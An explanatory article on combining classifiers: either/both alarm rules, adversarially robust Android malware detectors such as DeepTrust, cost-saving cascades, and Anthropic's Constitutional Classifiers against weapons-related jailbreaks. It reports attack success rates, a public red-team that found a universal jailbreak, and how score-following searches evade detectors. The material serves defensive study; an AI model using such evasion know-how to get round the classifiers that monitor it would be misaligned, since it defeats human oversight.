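
### Either flags, or both flag

A team doesn't have to choose between the two. It can run a robust simple model beside an accurate deep one and raise an alarm if either flags a file, or only if both do. The robust one could be a monotonic model, for example. If A and B make their errors independently, the results are:

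| Rule | Ordinary malware caught | Altered malware caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 99% | 20% | 999 |
| B alone | 95% | 90% | 999 |
| Either flags | 99.95% | 92% | 1,997 |
| Both flag | 94% | 18% | 1 |

Under the "either" rule, which flags a file if either detector does, an attacker needs one altered file that fools both detectors. The combination is therefore at least as hard to evade as the more robust detector. Under the "both" rule, which flags a file only if both detectors do, fooling one is enough, so the combination is at most as hard to evade as the weaker detector. Both limits hold whether or not the detectors' errors are independent.

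The comparison in the table is unfair to the single detectors, since the "either" rule raises twice as many false alarms. To bring the total back to about 999, the team would have to raise both thresholds, which loses some detections. With the "both" rule, the team could lower both thresholds, but this relies on the detectors flagging different benign files. If one detector flags an unusual installer, the other may well flag it too. If A and B flagged exactly the same benign files, requiring both to flag would remove no false alarms.

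Combining detectors adds little when they miss the same malware, so the useful measurement is the share of A's misses that B catches. For altered malware in the example, A misses 80% and B misses 10%, so B catches at least seven-eighths of A's misses. For ordinary malware, B might catch none of them. Both might also miss an attack family that was absent from their training data.

*Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) tested two linear detectors on about 100,000 apps. Projected gradient descent with ε = 0.1 cut F1 scores by 68% to 84%, and combining the two models helped only marginally. One would expect this from two linear models that use the same features. If the combination averages their scores, it is also a linear model.

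Deep networks can share weaknesses too. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) tested six Android detectors, including ensembles that averaged several networks, against 26 attacks. Averaging improved robustness when the individual networks were already fairly robust, but had unpredictable effects when they were vulnerable. It didn't restore the accuracy lost during adversarial training, and even lowered accuracy on both malicious and benign apps. Attacks that imitated benign apps or mixed several methods still evaded every detector.

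### DeepTrust and the 2025 Android competition

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organized a competition in robust Android malware detection at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning. Entrants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The test apps came from 2020 to 2022. There were three tracks:

- Track 1 altered feature vectors. Detectors could use only DREBIN's features, of which the training data contained about 1.46 million. The attacker knew the features, saw the detector's score and could change up to 100 of them. The winner was the detector that still caught the most malware after 100 changes.
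- Track 2 altered real apps, with a limit of 100 changed features, and used only changes that left the app in working order.
- Track 3 involved no attack. It measured how well detectors held up on newer apps, using F1 scores from four successive periods.

In the first two tracks, a detector could flag at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps. The organizers then measured its detection rate on 1,250 malicious apps. The attacks were genetic searches, which try many combinations of changes, keep those that lower the detector's score most, and recombine them.

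DeepTrust, the winner of Track 1 (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), uses two networks with the same architecture, one with strong adversarial training and the other with weak. The system flags an app if the first network gives it a score of at least 0.78. Otherwise, it flags the app if the second network's score is at least 0.5. If neither score is high enough, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps determines whether to accept the second network's "benign" verdict. If the verdict is rejected, the system flags the app if the first network's score is at least 0.5.

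| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware caught, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Its first network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Its second network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
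| Boosted trees | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

The first network alone would have exceeded the 1% limit on false positives. Combining it with the second reduced false positives to 49 apps, one fewer than the maximum, and kept most of the robustness. Boosted trees, which had done well in Zaro's tests on network flows, caught almost nothing after the attacker made 25 changes. This attacker could add features from a huge list, while the one in Zaro's tests could adjust only 42 features.

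DeepTrust caught 3.7 times as much malware as Sec-SVM after 100 changes to the malware, but it also flagged more than twice as many benign apps, which may explain some of its lead. Although DeepTrust won, its figures are poor for daily use. At its false positive rate of 0.98%, the company with a million files a day would get about 9,800 false alarms, and fewer than 800 correct ones if no malware was altered.

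In a separate experiment, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues paired an ordinary network with each of four hardened ones and compared simpler cascades with averaging. One hardened network on its own caught 16.4% of malware after 25 changes. The cascade raised this to 22.2%, while averaging the two networks' scores lowered it to 14.7%. They attribute the cascade's success to networks that represent the data differently. A simpler explanation is that these cascades are equivalent to the "either" rule, since they flag an app exactly when at least one of the two networks gives it 0.5 or more. Under that rule, a very low score from one network can't cancel a high score from the other, as it can in an average.

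Their evidence that more dissimilar networks do better is doubtful. The best result, 40.1% after 25 changes, is listed for the pair whose scores were least correlated. But the cascade listed for another pair caught 82.2% of unaltered malware, while one of its members alone caught 84.2%. That is impossible under an "either" rule if every network used the same threshold. Swapping the two cascades' results would remove the contradiction, but it would also give the best result to the more similar pair.

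DeepTrust may also have disrupted the competition's search. Suppose a change lowers the first network's score from 0.80 to 0.70. The second network now decides, and if it gives the app 0.95, the score the attacker sees goes up. The search would then discard a change that had fooled the first network. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a strength, but it resembles gradient masking. An attack designed to lower both scores together would be a better test.

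DeepTrust was not an official entry in Track 2, but its designers ran the test themselves and report that it caught 77.7% of the altered apps, compared with 35.8% for the best official entry. Altering the 1,250 malicious apps let only about eight more of them past DeepTrust. However, the Track 2 search also followed the detector's score, so the same doubt applies to this result. In Track 3, DeepTrust scored 0.782, second to plain DREBIN at 0.793.

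### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier model

Another kind of cascade saves computing time. A fast model scores every file, passes those that look clearly benign, and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate model. If the first model takes 1 unit of time per file, and the second takes 20 units but sees only 5% of the files, the average time per file is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, a tenth of the time needed to run the second model on everything.

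When a fast model passes suspicious files to a more accurate one, an alarm requires both models to flag the file, so malware that gets past the first model never reaches the second. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to send on almost all malware, including altered malware. This is practical because the first model's false positives use some computing time but don't cause alarms by themselves. If the first model sends on 5% of benign files and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%.

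### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published figures for such a system outside malware detection. Its classifiers monitor conversations with a language model and stop those that seek detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers wrote a list of rules, or "constitution", describing permitted and forbidden content, and used language models to generate training examples from it.

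*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, either of which could stop a conversation. With safety training alone, about 14% of a sample of attack prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

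For a later version, Sharma and colleagues added more harmless examples and tested many pairs of thresholds, keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed limits. Synthetic attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% for the unguarded model, and computation rose by 23.7%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so a low average can hide a larger increase for one group of users.

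Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one team found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced two main changes. First, a single classifier now judges the output together with the input, because some answers look harmless until you read the question. This improved protection but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Second, a first stage that uses little compute now runs before this classifier. The table compares four systems. A "serious breach" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

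| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger model second | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger model second | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The small model in the third row costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, which sees about 10% of traffic. Per exchange, that is 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the cost. (Much of the saving over the second row came from a newer and more efficient large model.)

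The probe in the last row adds almost no compute in the first stage because it is a linear model that reads activations the language model has already computed while writing its answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so total compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the compute needed to run the language model.

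The probe also helps with the final decision, which is based on a weighted average of its score and the larger model's. This worked better than averaging the larger model's score with the small model's, although the small model takes far more compute than a probe. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger model's than the small model's were, which suggests that the two shared fewer errors. Averaging helped here, but both the probe and the larger model were already good detectors, as Li and Li would have predicted.

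Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement because the two figures come from different measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older type of system again, it refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% counts all refusals, so refusals of harmless requests make up at most 0.05% of requests.

The breach rates are based on very few breaches. The final system had one serious breach in about 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours. Paid testers also found none for the version that runs the small model first, but experts outside that program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.
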